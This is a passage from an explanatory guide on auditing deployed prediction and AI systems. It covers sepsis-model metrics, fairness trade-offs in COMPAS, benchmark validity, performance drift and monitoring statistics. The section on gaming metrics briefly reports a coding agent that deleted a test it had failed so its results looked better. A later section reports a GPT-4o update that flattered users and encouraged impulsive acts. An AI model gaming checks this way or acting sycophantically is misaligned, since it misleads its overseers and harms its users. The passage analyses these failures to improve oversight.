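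In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version performed much better, with an AUROC of 0.82–0.92, compared with 0.65–0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Its AUROC was still 0.80–0.90 when only predictions made before doctors acted were counted. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

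Most of the better model's alarms are still false. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision was between 13% and 26%. Precision was 20% at the site with the highest AUROC, 0.92, but 26% at a site with an AUROC of 0.85, because sepsis was more than three times as common at the second site.

The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the other 70%, so it gave a usable warning in about 42% of all sepsis cases.

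How an auditor counts alerts also makes a large difference. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) scored the second version in two ways at three hospitals around Boston. When each hospital stay was counted once, using its highest score, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every correct one. When every hour was checked for whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. These hospitals used a version that Epic had not adapted to their patients. The four health systems in the larger study used an adapted version, and its AUROC for sepsis within 12 hours was 0.75–0.85. But precision counted this way was only 3–5%, similar to the Boston figure of about 4%.

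The result also depends on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the second version's scores for 198,494 hospital visits with three established definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 for the definition American hospitals use in quality reporting, 0.89 for the one most common in research, and 0.85 for one designed for public health surveillance. Precision was highest for the research definition at every threshold, although its AUROC was second highest.

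In about two-thirds of those visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and almost none of these patients had sepsis. Patients with minor problems such as a sprained ankle are easy to rank below those with a dangerous infection, so including many of them raises the AUROC. Among people admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for the research definition was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

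Dutta and colleagues also repeated the timing test. The AUROC for the research definition did not fall when they counted only predictions made before orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) therefore argues that hospitals should evaluate early warning separately for each model.

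The definition also determines which warnings count as early. At the four health systems, the typical correct warning came between two and ten hours before the patient met the research definition. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before that point. A warning two hours ahead therefore counts as early in the statistics but could come five hours after a doctor would have wanted to treat the patient. Doctors at the four systems often acted later than the clinicians in the study recommended, and the typical correct warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before those doctors acted.

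### Output and outcome

All the metrics so far compare a system's output with a label in the data. An outcome metric measures how using the system affects people. The two can diverge when the label is a convenient substitute for what the deployer cares about.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. It predicted each patient's future health care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5% of all patients receiving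 it.

An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs might have found nothing wrong. If two patients are equally ill but one costs $6,000 a year instead of $10,000 because they cannot easily get to a clinic, even a perfect prediction of cost ranks that patient lower. To find the problem, the auditor had to measure illness directly, as Obermeyer and colleagues did using signs such as uncontrolled disease.

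Measuring outcomes is also difficult. When Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reported Kamran's results, an Epic spokesperson replied that several organisations had published on the model's benefits to patients. This defence is reasonable because a model that ranks patients poorly could still save lives by making staff more alert. However, Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested Epic's model improved outcomes. It compared patients before and after the hospital introduced alerts, and the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%.

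That study identified sepsis from billing codes, and the alerts may lead staff to record sepsis in milder cases that they would previously have called something else. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded sepsis patients died before the alerts were introduced. Afterwards, staff record 100 similar cases with 20 deaths, plus 50 milder cases with two deaths. The death rate drops from 20% to 15% and the odds of dying fall by about 31%, even if the alerts changed no patient's outcome. An auditor can check for this by counting deaths among all patients with a suspected infection, whatever diagnosis the staff recorded.

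### Equal precision or equal error rates

An auditor may also want a metric to be equal across groups of people, but some kinds of equality are incompatible. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compared scores in Broward County, Florida, with defendants' records over the next two years, counting a score of 5 or more as higher risk.

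| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Precision (share of those labelled higher risk who reoffended) | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders labelled low risk) | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that Northpointe's COMPAS tool was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a higher-risk label as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups. The same data supported both the difference in error rates and the similar reliability.

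Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two kinds of equality conflict. Take a group of *N* defendants with base rate *p*, so that *Np* of them reoffend. If the false negative rate is FNR, the tool correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them. If its precision (also known as positive predictive value, or PPV) is known, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alerts for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of false alerts, and dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

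FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For Black defendants in Broward County, this is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45, and for white defendants 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23, matching the table.

If the tool had a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% for both groups, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. If it instead had a false negative rate of 35% and a false positive rate of 30% for both groups, precision would be 70% for Black defendants and 58% for white defendants. All three metrics can be equal for both groups only if the base rates are equal or in extreme cases, such as a tool that never raises a false alert.

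One argument for ProPublica's metric is that it counts the errors that harm defendants. A defendant who would not have reoffended may spend months in jail because of a wrong label, even if the label is reliable on average. In Broward County, the chance of being wrongly labelled depended heavily on race. Chouldechova shows that when a higher score brings a harsher penalty, unequal error rates lead to unequal penalties for people who behaved the same way afterwards. The base rates are also open to question because ProPublica, following Northpointe's guidance, counted new arrests rather than new crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a tool that predicts arrests with equal precision across races overstates Black people's risk of committing crimes.

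Northpointe argues from the position of the judge, who sees a score but doesn't know what the defendant will do. If a score of 7 meant a different risk for each race, the judge would have to adjust for race or treat people of equal risk unequally. The court could equalise false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for Black defendants, but it would then release some of them while detaining white defendants with the same risk, and some of the additional people released would commit further crimes. A tool that is fair in Northpointe's sense would have unequal false positive rates wherever base rates differed, so unequal rates alone can't show that the designers did something wrong.

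Chouldechova found a large imbalance even at the higher threshold that critics said ProPublica should have used. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data included too many reoffenders, and that the correct overall reoffending rate was 36.2%, not 45.1%. This correction has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. By the formula, however, it would lower overall precision from 61% to about 52%, so nearly half the defendants labelled higher risk did not reoffend.

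Northpointe's own criterion also reveals a problem by sex, though not by race. Among people rated high risk, ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. The same label therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Which metric should take priority depends on what the deployer does with the output. The false positive rate should get the most weight if a high score leads to detention. If a high score leads to a place on a drug treatment programme, the auditor should compare false negative rates, because the people with most to lose are those the tool wrongly leaves out. Better prediction also reduces the conflict between metrics. If precision were 90% and the false negative rate 10% for both groups, their false positive rates would be 11% and 6%, a gap of about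 4 percentage points instead of 18.

### Whether a benchmark measures what it names

The name of a language model metric can mislead, as when people treat a score on GPQA's science questions as proof of reasoning. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) assessed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, with 29 expert reviewers. For each benchmark, they distinguished the ability it is meant to measure, the task used as a proxy for that ability and the scoring method. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve school arithmetic word problems, and the model gets a point only if its answer exactly matches the official one.

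The reviewers found weaknesses at each stage. About 78% of the papers defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain English. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

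These percentages depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The review covers published academic benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about the tests that AI companies run privately.

Even a sound test can mislead. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on it may still fail when the numbers are large, so its score is not evidence that it can check a company's invoices.

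Benchmarks can also measure skills they aren't meant to test. About a fifth of those in the review required answers in a fixed format, so a correct answer in the wrong format is marked wrong. To find out whether formatting affects scores, Bean and colleagues recommend testing it separately and allowing retries.

A more general check is to compare results across tests. Scores on a reasoning benchmark should rise and fall with scores on other reasoning tests (convergent validity) and much less with scores on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). If they track scores on a vocabulary test just as closely, the benchmark probably measures general knowledge or model size. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this approach to 56 benchmarks.

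The lack of statistical tests matters most when models have similar scores. For example, if one model answers 82% of 500 questions correctly and another 80%, and their errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in favour of the second model to 7 in favour of the first. Comparing the two models question by question would usually narrow the interval.

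### How people and software game a metric

A metric tends to become less informative once somebody benefits from improving it, even if nobody is dishonest. This is known as Goodhart's law. American hospitals report how well they follow a standard package of sepsis care, and Kamran and colleagues note that this encourages them to treat early. Doctors may then order a lactate test at the first hint of infection. This improves the hospital's figures but makes the test a weaker sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, so an auditor who relies on it will date that suspicion too early.

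Training can lead software to do something similar. A developer who keeps whichever version of a model has the highest AUROC will favour versions that use inputs revealing what doctors already think, such as antibiotic orders. The coding agent that deleted a software test it had failed to convert also made its results look better without doing the work.

Many ways of improving a performance figure involve removing cases from it. A provider can exclude unreadable images or patients without a blood count. A hospital can meet a target for fewer alerts by silencing each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. This was probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones.

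The usual protection against gaming a metric is to pair it with another that gets worse if someone does so. For example, raising the threshold improves precision but increases the number of missed cases, so the auditor should report both. The auditor should also report the number of alerts alongside the average delay before treatment. For each figure, the auditor should state how many cases were excluded and read a sample of those cases.

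Secrecy helps with the test cases but not with the metric, so a deployer can publish the criteria and keep the cases secret. Staff can't work towards a standard they don't know, and a provider can fairly complain about failing a test whose criteria it never saw.

### Who should choose, and when

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms are worth one missed case. Suppose a miss does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm. For someone whose probability of having the condition is *q*, an alert does more good than harm on average if *qk* is greater than 1 − *q*, which means:

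*q* > 1/(1 + *k*)

For crime prediction, Chouldechova cites estimates that put *k*, the harm of missing a reoffender relative to the harm of wrongly labelling someone higher risk, anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15. If *k* is 2.6, a court should label a defendant higher risk when the chance of reoffending is above 28%. If *k* is 15, the cut-off is about 6%, which would probably cover nearly every defendant in Broward County, where more than a third reoffended. A person who might go to jail by mistake would choose a much lower *k* than most prosecutors would.

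The deployer should choose the threshold, after asking the operators and the people the system affects, because it is accountable for the results. The provider knows the model best but benefits from a threshold that makes the model look good. An auditor can calculate the consequences of each threshold, but has no particular authority to say how many unnecessary alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed infection. At Michigan, a hospital operations committee chose a threshold of 6 for the first sepsis model, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. The committee was the right kind of body to decide, but it needed local figures. A test on the hospital's own records would have shown that a threshold of 6 missed two-thirds of the cases.

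A hospital can't rely on another hospital's threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, needed 37.

The deployer should make these choices before anyone sees the results. Published AUROCs for the second version, across whole groups of patients, run from 0.53 to 0.94, depending on the hospital, the definition of sepsis and the way of counting. Someone who picked the metric afterwards could defend almost any verdict. Researchers who review medical studies often guard against this by registering their methods publicly in advance, as Patel and colleagues did. A deployer could do the same with a short dated document that states:

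- what counts as a correct answer, and who decides in doubtful cases;
- whether the unit is a person, a visit or a single prediction, and over what period;
- which cases the figures exclude;
- the threshold, and the lowest acceptable result overall and for each group;
- whether the estimate itself must reach that level or the lower end of its confidence interval must.

Whether a system passes a test can depend on whether the requirement applies to the measured value or to the lower limit of its confidence interval. If a camera recognises 16 of 20 people on a watchlist, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. With a requirement of 75%, the camera would pass on the measured value but fail on the lower limit.

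Software may also be unable to reach a required score. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a precision of 60% might be a good balance for sepsis alerts. Dutta and colleagues found that the second version did not exceed 50% precision at any threshold. A hospital that had set 60% in advance would have to reject the software or lower the requirement. If it lowered the requirement, the document would record the change and its date.

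An auditor who commits to metrics early may commit to the wrong ones. The 2021 study of Epic's model calculated AUROC without separating predictions made before treatment began from those made after. Kamran's later analysis separated them and was more revealing. An auditor who thinks of a better metric during an audit should use it, say it was added late, and report the original result as well. The deployer can then add the new metric to the document before the next audit.

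## When to test again

The time until the next audit should depend on how quickly the results of the last one go out of date. A retest is worthwhile if a change in the world, the software or the way people use it has affected performance, and if the test will detect the effect soon enough for someone to act.

Something has nearly always changed since the last test. Hospitals buy new equipment and treat different patients, and providers release new versions. People also change how they use a system. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Participants in the NIST workshops run by Rao and colleagues wanted a way to document "interpretive drift", their term for changes in people's behaviour caused by using a system. It is less certain that a given change will harm performance,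 or that a test will find the harm in time.

### How quickly performance declines

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated what happens when nobody retrains a model. They trained four common kinds of model on each of 32 datasets covering weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. They ran 20,000 trials for each of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. In each trial they picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, tested it on data from a later date, and divided the later error by the error at the time of training. Performance declined over time in 91% of the combinations, although they had chosen datasets without abrupt changes.

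The 91% figure includes everything from slow decline to sudden failure, and the models predicted quantities such as the next day's temperature, so it is a poor guide to how many medical or hiring systems decline. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then began to fail, while a linear regression stayed accurate. In other cases, the typical error barely changed but the gap between good and bad predictions widened, which an auditor who checked only the average error would miss.

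In medicine, calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, is often the first thing to go wrong. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of an event, about 20% of them have it. A model can lose calibration and still rank patients correctly, in which case its AUROC stays the same.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated the risk. In data on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, 4.1% of patients died in 2001, when the model's average prediction was 5.6%. By 2011, deaths had fallen to 2.8% and the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. A surgeon who lost 4% of patients in 2011 would have done much better than the model predicted but worse than average. Models of kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals,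 built on data from 2003, also increasingly overestimated the risk, although their AUROC stayed around 0.75 until 2012.

Kopanitsa measured both properties over 18 to 24 months in the four unaltered hospital systems. The calibration slope in the table should be 1, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. At a slope of 0.71, two patients whose predicted odds differ tenfold have actual odds that differ only about fivefold.

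| System | AUROC before launch | First six months | Later | Slope before launch | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Even in the first three months, the calibration slope fell by an average of 0.08, while the AUROC fell by 0.01. An early retest should therefore check calibration, but many hospitals have no earlier figure for comparison. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that developers had assessed calibration for only 32% during development and internal validation.

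Other clinical models have been stable. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained six models to predict delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals, using records up to 2017 or 2018, and tested them on later patients, up to 2021. The AUROCs did not differ significantly between years, even during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but by their calculations not enough to make the models less useful for decisions. Some of the researchers work for Dedalus, a health software company, and the team built the models it tested. They also mention another hospital that switched off a sepsis model after its alerts more than doubled during the pandemic.

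In Hong Kong, models that predicted deaths in intensive care lost little accuracy over a decade. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports that a model trained only on patients from 2008 had an AUROC of 0.85 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.88 for one trained on patients from 2017.

Performance can decline much faster when people's interests change or when someone is trying to defeat the system. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), the AUROC of a model that predicted which questions on the Stack Exchange forums would attract engagement fell from 0.76 to below 0.45, worse than guessing, in 52 weeks. The researchers therefore retrained it every quarter. But retraining does not always stop a decline. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed fraud-detection models over four successive periods. An unchanged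 model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained versions scored 6–10% higher but also declined.

Since useful life ranges from months to a decade, a deployer can't borrow a testing interval from another field, but it can sometimes estimate one from its own records. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a suitable procedure for loans. The researchers start with data up to the end of 2009 and test the model on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018, applying any update only to later years. A bank could repeat this with several testing intervals to see how much damage each would have allowed.

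### How a sycophantic update passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The sycophantic new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and separate tests of safety. Its staff spent time talking to the model. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to go ahead because of the positive results.

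None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it. The company had discussed the risk for some time but had not told its expert testers to look for it. It had also tested many of the changes in the release individually, and each had looked beneficial. It initially assessed that the changes had caused the sycophancy in combination. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which can favour agreeable answers.

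The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, so it was likely to reward the same fault as the training. A larger test with the same metrics would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, feedback from users and internal signals had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Watching the system in use had revealed a problem in two days that the tests had missed. But this fault was conspicuous, and millions of people could notice it. Users would be much less likely to notice slightly worse advice about medicines.

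OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when A/B tests looked good. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it recurs, but not faults nobody has thought to measure. A retest therefore needs an open-ended part as well as a fixed one. Experts could read a random sample of conversations and report anything that troubles them, and the deployer could decide beforehand who must respond to their concerns.

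### Calendar, events or continuous measurement

Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked whether monitoring should happen on a schedule, in response to events, or both. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

A *calendar* schedule, such as an audit every year, is easy to budget for and hard to put off. It can catch gradual changes that no one announces, like EuroSCORE's growing overestimates, but it is slow. German hospitals submit each year's quality data by the end of the following February, and the authorities compare each hospital's annual average with a national target. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) point out in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* that up to 18 months can pass between an event and any intervention, and that annual averages hide trends within the year.

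A calendar schedule can also miss a fault entirely. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding tool worse in spring 2026:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the tool used a lower default setting for how long the model reasons.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
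- From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to keep answers short reduced the quality of the code.

A company that tested the tool on 1 March and 1 June would have found nothing wrong on either date.

An *event-based* schedule calls for a test after a new version, a move to a new site, the arrival of a new group of users or an incident. This puts the effort where the risk is highest, but the deployer has to know that the event has happened. Anthropic's first two changes altered the tool and not the underlying models, so a rule to retest only after a new model would not have triggered a test. If testing waits for an incident, the system may already have harmed someone.

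The list of events also has to include small administrative ones. In Kopanitsa's data, worsening calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs and delays than with changes in patients' demographics. A new order form or laboratory connection may therefore be a better reason to retest than a gradual change in patients' ages. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposes hospital AI quality units whose staff would subscribe to internal mailing lists to learn about policy changes early.

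With *continuous* measurement, the timing depends on how the system behaves. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models of surgical risk from 2014 to 2023 and recalibrated each one whenever surveillance showed that its probabilities had drifted. The model for deaths was recalibrated twice, the one for pneumonia four times and the one for readmissions six times. The readmissions model was recalibrated twice in 2014, once each in 2017 and 2018, and twice in 2020. An annual schedule for this model would have been too slow in 2014 and 2020 and unnecessary in six of the other eight years. Recalibration restored the accuracy of the readmissions model but not that of the other two.

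Measuring errors continuously requires correct answers, which often arrive late, so many proposals track the system's output instead. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) tracked the share of mammograms that software classified as negative. They detected an abrupt change of 1.5 standard deviations in about five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* first adjusts the expected share of positive findings for factors such as patients' age and sex, so that a run of older patients does not set off an alarm.

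These methods miss errors that leave the output looking normal. If software that used to flag 90 real cancers and 50 healthy patients a month now flags 60 and 80, it still produces 140 alerts. The methods can also raise an alarm when a month's inputs are unusual but the software is working well. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that performance was a poor proxy for change in the data, and that detecting such change depended heavily on sample size.

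Continuous tests can also miss a fault that affects few cases. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an error in August 2025 that at first sent 0.8% of requests to one model to the wrong servers. Of 100 daily test requests sent through the normal route, fewer than one on average would have gone to the wrong servers. After a routine change on 29 August the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour. Users had complained since early in the month, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its tests did not capture the problem. It has since committed to running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

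A reasonable default is to chart inputs and outputs continuously, run a test with known answers after any significant change, and hold a full audit at least once a year even if the charts look normal. Rao and colleagues also quote the question of when to stop testing, and whether the release of a more powerful model is a reason to stop. A new release shouldn't end testing while people still use the old model, as more than 100 organisations did with Epic's first sepsis model.

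### How many cases a retest needs

Suppose a system made errors in 5% of cases when the deployer accepted it, and the auditor wants to know if the rate has risen to 8%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power). If *p*₀ is the old rate and *p*₁ the new one, the number of cases needed is approximately:

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

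The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The result is about 383 cases, which the auditor needs nearly four months to collect at 100 labelled cases a month.

The number of cases needed depends strongly on the size of the change. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 150 cases, while detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 3,100. The formula assumes that the auditor knows the old rate exactly. If the 5% is an estimate from an earlier test, each of the two tests needs about 834 cases.

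An auditor might test each month's 100 cases separately. If nothing has changed, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in twelve months is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The monthly tests are also weak. At the 5% level, an alarm requires ten or more errors, and a system with an error rate of 8% makes that many in only 28% of months.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced for factories in 1954, combines the evidence from successive months. The auditor keeps a running sum *C*, which starts at zero and can't fall below it:

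*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ)

Hubig and colleagues set *W* to ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) for each error and ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) for each correct result. With *p*₀ at 5% and *p*₁ at 8%, an error adds 0.470 to the sum and a correct result subtracts 0.032, so about 15 correct results cancel one error. The sum tends to fall back to zero when the error rate is 5% and to rise when it is 8%.

The auditor raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. If the auditor updates the sum once a month, the chance of a false alarm in *n* months is at most *n*e⁻ʰ, where *h* is the limit. A limit of 5.5 therefore keeps the chance below 5% for the whole year. In this invented run, the true error rate rises from 5% to 8% at the start of month 4:

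| Month | Errors in 100 cases | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.93 |
| 7 | 8 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 9 | 5.04 |
| 9 | 8 | 5.85 (alarm) |

If each month had been tested separately, only month 6 would have failed, and the auditor might well have dismissed one failure in nine tests as bad luck. The chart adds up the smaller excesses in the months around month 6.

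Detection still took six months, and the average for a rise of this size is about seven. If the error rate jumped to 15%, the chart would usually raise the alarm within about two months. A lower limit would detect changes sooner but cause more false alarms. To set the limit, Hubig and colleagues simulate many periods in which nothing has changed, record the highest sum in each, and pick a level that only a chosen share of the periods exceeds.

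In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues measured the trade-off for a model whose daily score dropped from 0.86 to 0.83, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.05. Their chart subtracts a fixed allowance from each day's shortfall and adds up the results.

| Alarm limit (standard deviations) | Daily allowance (standard deviations) | Average delay in detection | Average time between false alarms |
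|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 27 days | 404 days |
| 5 | 0.6 | 37 days | 1,251 days |
| 4 | 1 | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 5 | 1 | 424 days | 62,519 days |

The allowance of 1 works badly because the drop is only 0.6 standard deviations. The chart subtracts the allowance from each day's shortfall, so an average day adds nothing to the running total, and the alarm is raised only after a chance run of unusually bad days. The usual advice is to set the allowance to half the change one wants to detect, so one must decide in advance how large a change would matter.

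Charts often miss a decline in performance when there are few cases. Hubig and colleagues simulated hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 relevant patients a year. Most of their charts had low power, and in small hospitals most charts gave no alarm within the year even though performance had got worse. Small deployers of the same software could pool their results, although a fault at a single site would then be harder to see.

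### When an alert prevents the event it predicted

A chart of errors can also raise a false alarm about a system that works. Suppose software flags 100 patients a month, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment, and the treatment prevents deterioration in three-quarters of those who would otherwise deteriorate. In the first year, staff treat half of the flagged patients, and 25 of the 100 deteriorate. In the second year, staff trust the software more and treat 90% of them, and only 13 deteriorate. An auditor who counts only deteriorations as correct alerts will see precision fall from 25% to 13%, although the software is as good as before and patients are doing better.

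*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines the simplest remedy, which is to look only at patients who did not get the extra treatment, since it can't have changed their outcomes. But these patients aren't typical, because doctors tend to treat the patients with high scores, and the mix of untreated patients changes as doctors come to trust the software.

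Suppose the software correctly gives 800 patients a 10% risk and 200 patients a 40% risk, and doctors treat only patients in the 40% group. If they treat half of that group, 120 of the 900 untreated patients deteriorate, or 13%. If they treat 90% of it, 88 of the 820 untreated patients deteriorate, or 11%. The overall rate among untreated patients has changed, but 10% of those with a 10% score and 40% of those with a 40% score still deteriorate.

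Feng and colleagues therefore recommend charting how often untreated patients *with a given score* deteriorate. They show that this works under either of two conditions. One is that, among patients with the same score and the same values of any other recorded factors the auditor adjusts for, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This condition fails if doctors treat some patients first because of something not in the records, such as grey skin.

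The method can still work if this bias is constant. Suppose doctors always treat the sickest of the patients with a 40% score, so that only 30% of the untreated ones deteriorate. If the true risk for that score rises to 55% and the bias stays at ten points, the auditor will see a rise from 30% to 45%. The auditor can detect this change without knowing the size of the bias. But doctors' use of an alert tends to change with experience, so the bias may not stay constant.

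Feng and colleagues tested their chart on software that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the chart raised an alarm for a version that nobody had updated, while a continually retrained version remained well calibrated. They also warn that too much trust in a system can delay detection. In the example above, only 20 patients with a high score remain untreated, so an auditor would need a long time to notice that the score had become wrong.

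Another remedy is to weight each untreated patient by how unlikely they were to go untreated. If doctors treat nine in ten patients of a certain kind, each untreated one counts as ten. This requires a good estimate of how likely doctors were to treat each patient, and a few patients with very large weights can dominate the result.

The auditor can avoid these assumptions by withholding some alerts at random, where that is ethically acceptable. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) treats the choice between such experiments and ordinary records as part of designing a monitoring plan. Its example is a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. The plan has to specify whether the auditor will estimate how many patients return under current care or how many would return without the model's help, since ordinary records directly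 measure only the first.

### Retesting when the provider updates often

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, or about one every ten weeks. A deployer that collects 100 labelled cases a month would need almost four months to gather 383, so OpenAI would replace each version before the deployer could finish testing it. At ten minutes per case, an expert would need about 64 hours for 383 cases and 320 hours, or eight working weeks, for five such tests.

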